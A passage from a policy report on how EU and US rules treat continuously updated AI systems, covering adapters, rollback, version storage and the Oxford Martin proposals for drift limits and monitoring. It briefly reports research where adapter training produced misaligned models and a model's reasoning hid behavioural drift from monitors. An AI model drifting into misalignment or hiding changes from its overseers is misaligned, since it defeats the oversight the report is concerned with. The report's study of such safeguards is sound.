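The guidance also asks makers to state whether changes will be implemented automatically or by people. They must distinguish global adaptations, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. A private adapter would be a local adaptation, and a test at one hospital might not show how the device behaves at another. A maker could also specify in the protocol which results would lead it to restore the previous version.

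Outsiders cannot easily judge how well device makers document such changes. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that FDA submissions persistently lacked the technical details needed to evaluate a model's reliability and changes to it.

### Weekly updates with an adapter for each user

Suppose the hiring assistant has a shared model, which the company updates every Monday, and a private adapter for each recruiter. The table applies the EU rules, as they will stand from December 2027, to this assistant, and the US rules to a medical device built the same way.

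| Change | Hiring assistant in the EU | Medical device in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly update within the planned limits | No new assessment | No new submission |
| Weekly update outside the limits | New assessment if it affects compliance | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| New or retrained adapter | No new assessment if the first one covered adapters and their limits | No new submission if the plan covers local adaptations |
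| Customer adapts it for a different purpose, such as ranking staff for promotion | Probably a new assessment, with the customer as the new provider | Probably a new submission |
| New base model | Depends on what the first assessment foresaw | Depends on what the plan describes |

If the same company sold CodeBot instead, none of the changes in the EU column would require a conformity assessment, unless a customer used the assistant for a high-risk purpose.

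The adapters are the hardest part to test. With 10,000 recruiters and five age groups, checking the 2-point limit for every adapter would take about 59 million rankings. The company could avoid most of this testing by letting the adapters affect only how the assistant words its summaries, while the shared model does all the ranking. It would then have one ranking model to test each week.

Returning to the assessed version should not count as a substantial modification, because the assessment already covers it. It is less certain whether restoring a version saved after the assessment would count, so the company should include rollbacks among its planned changes.

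### Keeping a version and being able to restore it

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to contain the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions, the relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and signed and dated test reports, including reports on planned changes. A provider could meet these requirements without keeping any old weights.

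How much the operator has to store depends on what it wants to do later. For a model with 8 billion weights and one update a week, the hashes of a year's versions take up less than 2 kilobytes. A hash can be used to identify a surviving copy of a version, but not to run the model. The served weights take up 832 GB and would let an investigator test old versions. Full snapshots take up 5.8 TB and would also let the operator resume learning from any version. To restore a version quickly, the operator also needs the matching prompt, settings and servers.

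Article 15 of the Act comes closest to mentioning rollback. Providers can make a system robust through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). An operator could use snapshots for this, but the Act does not require them.

Regulators can require more in individual cases. Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Office can order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The order might include snapshots that the company had intended to delete at a user's request. The company would then have to reconcile the order with EU data protection law, which still applies.

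The AI Office can also order a company to correct a violation within a set period, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if it doesn't. A company that can restore the assessed version could comply within hours or days, while one that has kept only the documentation would have to retrain the model or take the product off the market.

### The Oxford proposals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current frameworks, including the AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. This is only partly true of the Act, which allows a model to keep learning after release but requires the provider to set limits on that learning beforehand. The Initiative proposes four further measures and acknowledges that none is fully developed.

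A drift limit would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation if it moved too far. No available measure of distance is adequate on its own. A model can stay within the exact limits that in-cell learning sets on every weight and still collapse. The behavioural drift that Kaplan measured depended heavily on whether reasoning was on. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the tests, the settings and the number of questions. Operators would also have to repeat the tests after every update, because of Bakman and colleagues' theorem.

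The Initiative hopes monitoring a model's internal mechanisms, such as the features that implement refusals, could reveal damage before its behaviour changes. The evidence so far is mixed. Activations in Kaplan's tests revealed drift that the model's reasoning hid, but the seven-trait monitor rarely gave an early warning.

The technical evidence for update logs is stronger, since X showed that training can be replayed exactly from a small log. After an incident, an operator could replay the training without a suspicious group of conversations and test whether the fault disappeared. This would also help determine whether the original training or later learning caused the harm, which the Initiative expects to become harder to tell. Reading the logged conversations might not be enough to find the cause, because of subliminal learning.

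The Initiative also proposes separating stable components, which contain the safety behaviour, from those that learn. Adapters already separate the learned weights, but this does not protect the safety behaviour while an adapter is in use. Nghiem and colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein, produced misaligned models by training adapters on a frozen base. A stable component would protect users only if it could overrule the part that learns, for example if it were a separate frozen model that checked each reply.

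Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model in real time after its release. They could already use secure hardware to check which weights a server has loaded, but testing how those weights behave takes longer, and a company like Cursor releases a new version every five hours. It would be more practical for regulators to approve the operator's procedure for testing, releasing and rolling back updates, and then test a random sample of versions. The FDA's change plans already work partly this way, since the agency reviews the procedure in advance and the maker applies it to each update.
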